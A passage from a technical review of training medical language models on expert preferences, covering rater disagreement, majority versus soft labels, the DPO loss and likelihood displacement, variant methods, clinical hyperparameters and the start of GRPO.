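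In later interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a reply is for. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly content with replies that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so B considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Rater C stressed users' cultural and social circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot know these, C wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

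Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that their average reflects nobody's judgement. A 4 from A and a 2 from C average to 3. On the boundaries scale, a 3 describes a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer, which is not what either psychiatrist had seen.

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists differed on principle, but the agreement statistics are weaker evidence than they look. C's strictness alone could produce the negative alpha, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that some raters scored high where others scored low. The small positive ICC suggests that the raters' rankings agreed slightly. Preference training uses only the order of two answers, so raters who differ only in strictness would choose the same answer from every pair, although C, who gave nearly everything a 2, would often have had no preference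 on this factor.

The wording of the scales may also have contributed. The boundaries scale requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, and C seems to have read this more literally than A did. A separate yes-or-no question about whether the reply says it comes from an AI would probably have settled that part of the dispute, leaving only how much it should count. On the harm scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave high scores, apparently found the replies safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues take those scores as a sign that C saw more danger, but the scores fit poorly with their picture of C as the most worried of the three.

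### How far three raters generalise

Jafari and colleagues claim only that specialists sometimes disagree this much, and three psychiatrists are enough to show that. Their study cannot show how common such disagreement is among doctors. The team chose the psychiatrists for their different specialties and outlooks, all three had trained in the United States, and none rated the same reply twice.

The ClinAlign physicians, who were unanimous on 55.2% of their pairs, agreed better. Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, conventionally called moderate. (That share of unanimous votes implies about 0.40 for a plain two-way choice, so the calculation may have included something else, such as ties.)

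Doctors agree less when a case depends on values. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. Eight physicians marked whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect four values: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.527. Most of their disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, and only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated that value. A separate panel of 25 physicians then chose between the options, with a kappa of only 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The researchers had designed the cases to divide people, so these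 figures are weak evidence about everyday questions.

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing models. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", this gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of a little under 0.4. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so consistently strict or lenient doctors, like those in the psychiatric study, had little effect. A specific criterion probably leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy.

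But differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82% of the variation unexplained. That share would include the effect of any clinical philosophy that made a doctor stricter on some cases and more lenient on others, as well as simple inconsistency. The HealthBench result therefore suggests that the large gaps in strictness Jafari and colleagues found are unusual, but it does not rule out differences in philosophy.

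### What a majority vote does

The usual way to combine votes is to take the majority, which can be more accurate than relying on one doctor. Suppose one answer really is better and three doctors each independently identify it 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

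By the same calculation, a majority vote is less reliable than one doctor when each doctor is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. Asymptomatic bacteriuria, which doctors often treat against the guidelines, could be such a case. The calculation also assumes that doctors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because those who trained in the same system share habits. A third vote adds little if all three would make the same mistake.

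The argument also depends on there being a right answer. Where doctors hold different but defensible views, a majority vote only shows which view had more supporters on the panel.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference training turns votes into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two answers. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) sets it out. Each answer has a reward r and a strength eʳ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

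P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted odds that an expert prefers answer 1 depend only on the gap between the two rewards, and equal e^gap. If two in three experts truly prefer answer 1, the odds are 2 to 1, so the gap must be ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training finds the gap by minimising the loss −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], where p is the label for answer 1 and q is the probability that the model gives it. A *hard* label sets p to 1 if the majority chose answer 1, while a *soft* label sets p to answer 1's share of the votes, here 2/3.

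| Reward gap | Predicted probability | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.67 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln 2 and rises if the gap widens further. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the gap towards infinity, as if the experts had been unanimous. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same result for DPO and finds that it holds for any value of β, the setting that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model. In practice, developers stop training long before then, and similar pairs with the opposite majority counteract the widening, but the split vote itself no longer limits the gap.

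In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label on general chat data with several votes per pair. Reward models trained on majority labels produced larger reward gaps and tended to predict probabilities less accurately, although the one trained on one of the datasets picked the better answer more often on a standard benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%). When the team used PPO to train a small model against these rewards, the version trained on majority-label rewards soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking.

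With soft labels, a gap of zero can mean either that every expert found the two answers equally good or that half strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other. Fang and colleagues address this ambiguity by having the reward model predict a spread as well as an average, using extra labels that rate roughly how good each answer is on its own.

Sometimes no set of rewards fits the votes. Suppose one psychiatrist ranks three replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. X would need a higher reward than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X, which is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses such cycles as a source of error when developers pool people's preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General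 Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe replacing pairwise preferences with individual rewards as an approximation. How often cycles occur among doctors is an open question, because most medical datasets compare only two answers per question.

### Noise or information

Those who treat disagreement as noise can point to how often people disagree with themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one rater in a public dataset had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These were lay raters, but specialists also contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, and only 53% of the second readings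 of atypical tissue matched the first.

HealthBench also gives some support to the view that competing schools of thought do not cause most disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, which is where competing schools of thought would be expected to cause more disagreement.

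*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why people disagreed in two general chat datasets. Errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements. Differing tastes in length (38% and 44%) and layout (20% and 32%) were more common. Standard reward models nevertheless favoured one answer about as firmly when people disagreed as when they agreed.

Jafari and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that the choice of how to combine votes determines who bears the risk. A cautious model that cuts conversations short and refers people elsewhere may fail users who have little other support, while a permissive one may fail someone in crisis. Using the majority vote as the label sets a policy on this trade-off without anyone having chosen it.

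Neither view suits every question. Treating a dissenting vote as an error is reasonable for the nursing-home resident, because a guideline supports one answer, but much harder to defend for the psychiatric patient who might be held against their will. When it is unclear whether a dissent is an error, a developer can give the same experts some of the cases again a few weeks later. Doctors who reverse their choices add noise. Those who repeat them may really disagree with their colleagues, or may just be reading the instructions differently, as A and C perhaps did with boundaries, so it helps to ask for their reasons.

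### What a developer can do

Clearer instructions and fuller case descriptions are the obvious first step. If the description says that the resident has no fever and has never had a transplant, two doctors no longer have to guess about either. These changes mostly take preparation time, but the benefit may be modest, because in HealthBench the categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

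In adjudication, the experts discuss a contested case or a senior colleague decides it. This works well when someone can point to a guideline or a misread test result. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, since one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy, and long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Adjudication also takes senior doctors' time, and it hides the dispute from later users of the data unless the team keeps the original votes.

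Some developers drop contested items. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, left out samples with high disagreement. Keeping only unanimous pairs would have removed about 3,150 of the ClinAlign team's 7,034 examples, including many of the close calls on which a model most needs guidance.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the option of giving more weight to reliable raters, which keeps all the cases. But if reliability means agreement with the other raters, this gives less weight to experts from a minority school of thought as well as to careless raters.

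Soft labels need no extra annotation once a team has several votes per pair. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that they suit language models, which already produce probabilities. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that a version of DPO with soft labels gave better answers than one with hard labels. However, three votes give only a rough estimate of how experts split. If two-thirds of all doctors prefer one answer, a panel of three will still be unanimous a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27). *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that with few votes per item, training on the individual votes in turn worked better than training on their average, though the experiments used images.

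Soft labels also don't reliably teach a model where people disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), models trained on split votes about sexism in Arabic comments were only slightly better than a simple word-based method at identifying the comments people disagreed about.

Training a separate model for each school of thought would preserve the differences between them. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before they start, so that a crisis line, for example, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits it. Each school would need its own data, and enough experts to distinguish its philosophy from one person's habits. General-purpose chatbots pose a further problem, because their developers don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

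The remaining approach is to train the model to say that practice differs. Current models already do part of this. In Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, the models' explanations mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. But in 82% of the cases, the typical model recommended the same option at least nine times out of ten, and its choices varied no more on cases that divided physicians than on the others. Even when the models weren't told to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the two options.

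A preference pair could correct this. For the psychiatric patient, the preferred answer would explain why doctors differ and what the decision depends on, and the rejected one would present a single option as standard care. But the model could then learn to hedge everywhere. Some doctors would give the nursing-home resident antibiotics, but an answer that presented this as a reasonable difference of opinion would mislead her. The training set therefore also needs pairs in which the hedged answer is rejected.

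## Training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived its loss from the same objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From the objective to the loss

That goal is a high average reward minus the KL penalty. For a prompt x, the best policy has the highest value of:

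average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here y is an answer, r(x, y) is its reward, π(y|x) is its probability under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. The average is over answers sampled from the policy, so the part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. All logarithms are natural.

Suppose a developer already knew the reward of every answer. The best policy would then be:

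π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The results no longer add up to one, so Z(x), their sum over every possible answer, divides them. To see why no policy does better, substitute this formula into the goal, which becomes:

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π = π*.

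The formula also shows how strongly β affects the best policy. If two in three experts prefer one answer, the gap between the two rewards is ln 2, or 0.69, under the Bradley–Terry model. The best policy multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by e^(0.69/β). With β at 1, this factor is 2, which matches the experts' split. With β at 0.1, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a two-to-one majority can make the policy almost certain to choose the preferred answer.

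Nobody can compute Z(x), because it requires a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so β log Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the subtraction. Write y_w for the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), and replace the unknown π* with π, the policy in training. The difference is then:

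m = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

This is the *margin*. Software can calculate it from four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The predicted probability that an expert prefers y_w is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(m)

Each of the two terms in m is an *implicit reward*. It is positive when the model being trained gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one.

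Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the shortcut does not, in principle, limit what can be learned. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and the implicit reward can represent one function from every such group. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. But the KL penalty is used only to derive the loss, and the loss is computed only on the answers in the pairs, so it does not measure how far the policy has drifted on any other answer.

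### Which pairs move the model most

Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). Each pair's contribution is weighted by β × σ(−m), where σ(−m) is 0.88 when the margin is −2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.05 when it is 3. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and very little to pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

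"Wrongly" here refers to the change since training began. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and the same weight, including pairs on which the model already strongly favours the preferred answer. A pair can also have a positive margin while the rejected answer stays more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40. If training narrows the gap by 5, the margin is 0.5 with β at 0.1, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable (e⁵). Developers often report "reward accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive margin, but a high share does not establish that the model now writes the preferred answer.

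### One loss, two very different results

In this invented example, β is 0.1 and the preferred answer advises against antibiotics for the nursing-home resident. Log-probabilities near −40 are normal for a whole answer because its probability is the product of the probabilities of many tokens.

| | Reference model | Training run A | Training run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −40 | −38 | −43 |
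| Log-probability, rejected answer | −42 | −45 | −50 |
| Implicit reward, preferred answer | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answer | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In run A, the preferred answer becomes about seven times as probable, as the developer hoped. In run B, it becomes only a twentieth as probable as before, but the rejected answer's probability falls so much further that the loss is exactly the same as in run A. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which might be rewordings of the doctor's advice or something no doctor ever reviewed.

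Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. They call it benign when the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind by training models with DPO on a single prompt, where the model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. A geriatrician could easily create a similar pair by preferring "No, not without symptoms"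 to "Never", since pregnant women are an exception. One-token answers exaggerate the effect, but the same researchers also found it in full sentences. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to similarity between the two answers in a pair. A model represents text internally as vectors, and when the two answers have similar vectors, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one. They built a similarity score from these vectors and removed the highest-scoring pairs, which protected the refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to similar answers, and finds it on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs.

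Pairs in which the rejected answer differs from the preferred one in a single detail are the most likely to cause displacement, which complicates the case for using them. A developer who does use them needs to keep the probability of the preferred answer from falling, either by mixing in supervised training or by applying the loss only to the words that differ.

### Settings, with values from clinical models

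β is usually 0.1 in medical work. Li and colleagues used that value for their model of digestive disorders, Tanna and Jindal for licensing-exam questions, and Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LDP*, for a model that writes colonoscopy reports. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DxDirector*, describe 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range. A margin of 0.5 requires the log-probabilities to shift by 5 in total when β is 0.1, but only by 1 when β is 0.5. A low β therefore lets the policy move further before a pair's weight fades. A shared default is not evidence that 0.1 is best for medical pairs, and a higher value is worth trying when the model drifts.

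The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, varies much more:

| Model | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate | DPO rate relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive disorders (Li and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | the same |
| Step-by-step diagnosis (Xu and colleagues) | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1/19 |
| Questions about medical images (*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/20 |
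| Colonoscopy reports (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/200 |

The learning rates for medical images deserve the most trust, because that team tuned the rate separately for each method on validation data. Zhou and colleagues' SFT rate is high because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights and works with larger steps. A reasonable starting point for DPO is a twentieth of the SFT rate or less, and small changes can matter. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to teach a model new facts, doubling the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ lowered ordinary DPO's final score on a reading test from 54.6 to 47.0. Tanna and Jindal used the highest DPO rate of these teams, 10⁻⁵, which may have contributed to their weak results with DPO.

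A few passes through the pairs are usually enough. Li and colleagues used two, and the medical imaging study used three. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so later passes can keep widening it even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Many developers mix supervised training into DPO. The simplest version adds a weighted SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. In run B above, this term would have grown as the preferred answer became less probable, and would have pushed its probability back up. Li and colleagues instead mixed some of their SFT examples into the DPO stage. Their model's diagnosis score rose from 0.55 before training to 0.70 after SFT and 0.75 after DPO. Its score for interviewing a patient over several turns fell from 0.57 to 0.47 after SFT, then rose to 0.61 after DPO. They did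 not run DPO without the SFT examples, so we don't know how much those examples contributed.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that adding a supervised term to DPO does not fully protect a model's existing abilities. Yuan trained a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs about companies' financial filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token, plus an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. Over eight runs, the preferred answers stayed about as probable as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from making rejected answers less probable. Accuracy barely changed at extracting facts from a filing (97.5% before, 97.0% after) and fell slightly at writing structured search commands (98.8% to 95.2%). But accuracy at sorting queries under five short labels fell from 93.8% to 63.6%.

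The preference data contained no sorting examples, and most of its preferred answers were long analyses. It had no extraction examples either, so the missing examples alone do not explain the loss. Yuan did not test DPO without the SFT term, which might have done worse. The result still matters for a medical model that both explains things to patients and assigns them a triage category, because preference training on the explanations could make the triage less accurate.

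The last setting is which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, ordinary DPO scored 56.0 at its best checkpoint and 54.6 at the end, while IPO, a variant of DPO, fell from 55.7 to 46.0. Comparing only the final checkpoints would make IPO look far worse, although the two peaked at nearly the same level. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, where DPO collapsed over repeated passes, chose its SFT checkpoint at the point where the loss on validation data stopped improving. For DPO, the clinical score on validation cases is a better guide than the loss, since the loss can fall while answers get worse. The final test needs different cases, because the best of many checkpoints will have scored well partly by luck.

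### When to use KTO, IPO, ORPO or SimPO

| Method | What it changes | When to consider it |
|---|---|---|
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Data: single answers marked good or bad, not pairs | Doctors accept or reject drafts without comparing them |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Loss: a fixed target for the gap between the answers | Labels are one-sided and DPO keeps widening the gap |
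| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Loss: SFT and a preference term together, with no reference model | There is no SFT model yet, or memory is short |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Loss: average log-probability per token, with no reference model | Preferred and rejected answers differ in length |

KTO suits much of the feedback that hospitals already have, such as records of which drafts doctors used and which they discarded. *GPO* (2025) describes KTO's loss, which raises the implicit reward of each desirable answer above a baseline and lowers that of each undesirable answer below it. Developers can weight the two kinds of answer separately to compensate when rejections are rare.

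IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between a target and the gap, which is the margin before multiplication by β. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives this loss as (gap − 1/(2β))², so the target is 5 when β is 0.1. Runs A and B both have a gap of 5, so IPO would give each a loss of zero. IPO stops the gap from growing without limit but does not stop displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with IPO too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) scales the formula differently, which makes the target 10 for the same β, so developers should check which formula the code uses before copying a value of β.

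ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the odds of the rejected answer are high relative to those of the preferred one. SimPO compares the answers' average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set amount. Neither needs a reference model in memory, but this leaves nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point.

There is little evidence for choosing among the methods on quality. Li compared 20 versions of the loss, including DPO, on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and training with each version five times. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 percentage points worse. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored higher than DPO (85.8% against 83.9%). On general tests unrelated to the training problems, the methods differed by less than one percentage point at either size.

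Medical comparisons are smaller. Zhou and colleagues had seven physicians score colonoscopy reports out of 10. The SFT model scored 6.7, and adding DPO raised this to 7.2, while SimPO left it at 6.7 and ORPO lowered it to 6.6. The detailed scores for the DPO model cover only four selected cases. Zhou and colleagues argue that SimPO's length adjustment suppressed clinical detail, citing a drop in two measures of overlap with reference reports, but the DPO model dropped further on one of them. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), KTO and SFT beat DPO on overlap with reference replies, a measure that favours imitation. The form of the available feedback is therefore a better basis for choosing a method than any of these rankings.

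### Rewarding the words that decide a case

DPO gives each answer a single implicit reward, regardless of length. If two answers open with the same words, those words have the same probabilities in both and cancel out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Everything after the first difference counts, including sentences that are identical in both, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. A report that puts a shadow in the left lung instead of the right has one wrong word, but the loss doesn't identify it.

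In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues studied what this does to models that read medical images. They trained one model with DPO, one with MMedPO, which weights each pair by its clinical importance, and one with their own method, FIRE-MPO. They then used a tagging program to mark the medical words, such as findings and locations, in a set of correct chest X-ray reports, and recorded which of the three models had raised the probability of those words most.

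On medical words, the DPO model came top on 14% of the reports, MMedPO on 27% and FIRE-MPO on 59%, compared with a third each by chance. On non-medical words, DPO came top most often, at 36%. The 14% is the share of reports on which DPO beat both other models, not the share of its reward that went to medical words. FIRE-MPO's lead is partly due to its loss, which targets medical words directly. But DPO was well below chance on medical words and slightly above it on the rest, which suggests that much of its effect was on general phrasing.

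They also examined a common way to avoid paying experts, which is to use the reference answer from the SFT data as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the model's are long and explanatory, so a model can tell them apart by style alone. After training on such pairs, the model matched the references' length and its reward accuracy rose, but its medical accuracy hardly changed. On open questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, accuracy was 47.5% before preference training and 47.8% after. With the same loss, it reached 55.4% when the team built the pairs by editing the model's own answers. On VQA-RAD, a radiology set with shorter answers, writing both answers in the reference style worked better overall than editing the model's own (61.2% against 58.1%), so matching the two styles seems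 to be what matters.

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) similarly criticises DPO on medical reports, where findings are mixed with clinically irrelevant differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues' colonoscopy pairs also have this weakness, because the preferred answers were endoscopists' own reports and the rejected ones came from the base model. Terminology and usability made up 30% of the physicians' score, so part of its rise from 6.7 to 7.2 may reflect a more professional style.

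FIRE-MPO changes both the pairs and the loss:

- **Pairs.** The model answers a question about an image. If the answer is wrong, another language model replaces only the incorrect phrases, which gives the preferred answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. If the answer is right, it becomes the preferred one, and the other model inserts a plausible error to make the rejected one.
- **Reward.** The margin includes only the words that differ between the two answers.
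- **Images.** Software adds noise to the part of the image that shows the finding, and training on this damaged copy reverses the preference, with a weight of 0.1. This discourages the model from giving the right answer when it has no visible evidence for it.
- **Anchor.** A KL penalty on individual tokens, with a weight of 0.01, works in both directions. One direction discourages the policy from dropping wording that the reference model uses, and the other discourages it from adopting wording that the reference model finds unlikely.

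Training used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass over the data. The table gives average scores over two sets of image questions and one set of chest X-ray reports. RRPO and Mask-DPO are earlier methods that also restrict the reward to parts of an answer.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Mask-DPO | RRPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 61.2 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
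| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 63.2 | 62.7 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 67.4 |

FIRE-MPO beat DPO by about five points on each model but beat the best earlier method by only 1.3 to 1.6 points, so most of its advantage over DPO seems to come from an idea it shares with that method, rewarding the relevant words. On closed questions from VQA-RAD, such as yes-or-no questions, the medical model scored slightly lower with FIRE-MPO (71.3%) than with DPO (71.7%). On X-ray reports, a score designed to count clinical errors rose from 71.7 with DPO to 80.7 with FIRE-MPO.

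Further tests measured the separate effects of the method's parts. On SLAKE, switching from reference-style pairs to minimally edited ones while keeping the DPO loss raised accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. Switching to the FIRE-MPO loss as well raised it to 68.1%. Removing the KL penalty lowered the X-ray report score from 80.7 to 58.4, because a reward on a few words leaves the rest of the answer unconstrained. Using the penalty in either direction alone prevented most of that drop. The damaged images added only 0.4 points to the average.

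Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested only radiology, and their method depends on other models to find and edit the decisive phrases. GPT-4o-mini helped build the question pairs and also judged the answers, and no clinicians rated the results. The minimal edits, the restricted reward and the KL penalty are the parts most worth copying for text-only work. Together they also allow training on nearly identical pairs with less risk of displacement, although the team did not measure displacement directly.

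### Warning signs during training

The most useful graph shows the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers as separate lines, because a growing margin between them can look like progress even while the preferred answers become less likely. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that under DPO the implicit reward of preferred answers rose briefly and then fell steadily, while the margin grew to about 27.

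The first pass through the data is a good time to check whether preferred answers are losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred answers over four passes and found that 99.63% of those that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later one. The figure comes from one experimental setting, but it suggests that developers should not wait for a recovery. Lowering the learning rate, raising β, adding an SFT term and removing very similar pairs are all reasonable responses. Before changing anything, developers should sample some answers, because a fall in probability is harmless if the model now gives the same advice in other words.

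A growing margin with flat clinical accuracy is another bad sign. In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers in a medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters, but accuracy changed little. The margin can mislead even when it is measured on held-out pairs. In Yuan's runs, the held-out margin almost equalled the training margin (6.98 against 7.12), which ruled out simple memorisation, but sorting accuracy still fell by 30 points.

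A shift in style can show in the length and layout of answers before it shows in accuracy. If reward accuracy climbs quickly while the typical answer length moves towards that of the preferred answers, the preferred and rejected answers probably differ in style. The remedy is to rebuild the pairs, because further training on them would only reinforce the shift.

Skills that the pairs do not cover need their own small tests, run from the start of training. Yuan's model had lost 8.6 points on sorting by step 20 of 180, when the margin was still below 1. Someone should also read the failures, because a strict comparison with the answer key can mark correct answers wrong. Partway through training, the model's extraction accuracy was 61.6% by that comparison but was really 98.8%. The model had only changed how it wrote section numbers.

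In the bacteriuria example, a developer could sample twenty answers about the nursing-home resident at every checkpoint, and twenty about a pregnant woman with the same test result. If advice against antibiotics becomes more common for both, the developer should stop the run and add pairs in which treatment is the preferred answer.

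## Training on groups of scored answers with GRPO

DPO trains the model only on answers collected beforehand. If the model develops a new mistake during training, none of the pairs will contain it. GRPO has the model write fresh answers at every step, so it needs a way to score any answer the model might write. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after GRPO.

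### One training step

For each question, a training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question, while most medical teams sample four or eight.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The program converts each reward into an *advantage*, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.
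4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits.
5. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

Suppose the model writes four answers about the nursing-home resident with bacteria in her urine. One advises against antibiotics, lists the warning symptoms and earns 1. Two advise against antibiotics but omit the symptoms, and earn 0.5 each. The last prescribes a five-day course and earns 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and does nothing with the two in the middle. If the other three answers had all earned 1, an answer worth 0.5 would have an advantage of −1.73. The same answer can therefore gain or lose probability depending on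 the other answers in its group.

The limits in step 4 matter when a developer makes several updates from one batch of answers, because the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. For each token, ρ is its probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training looks for the highest average, over all answers and their tokens, of:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

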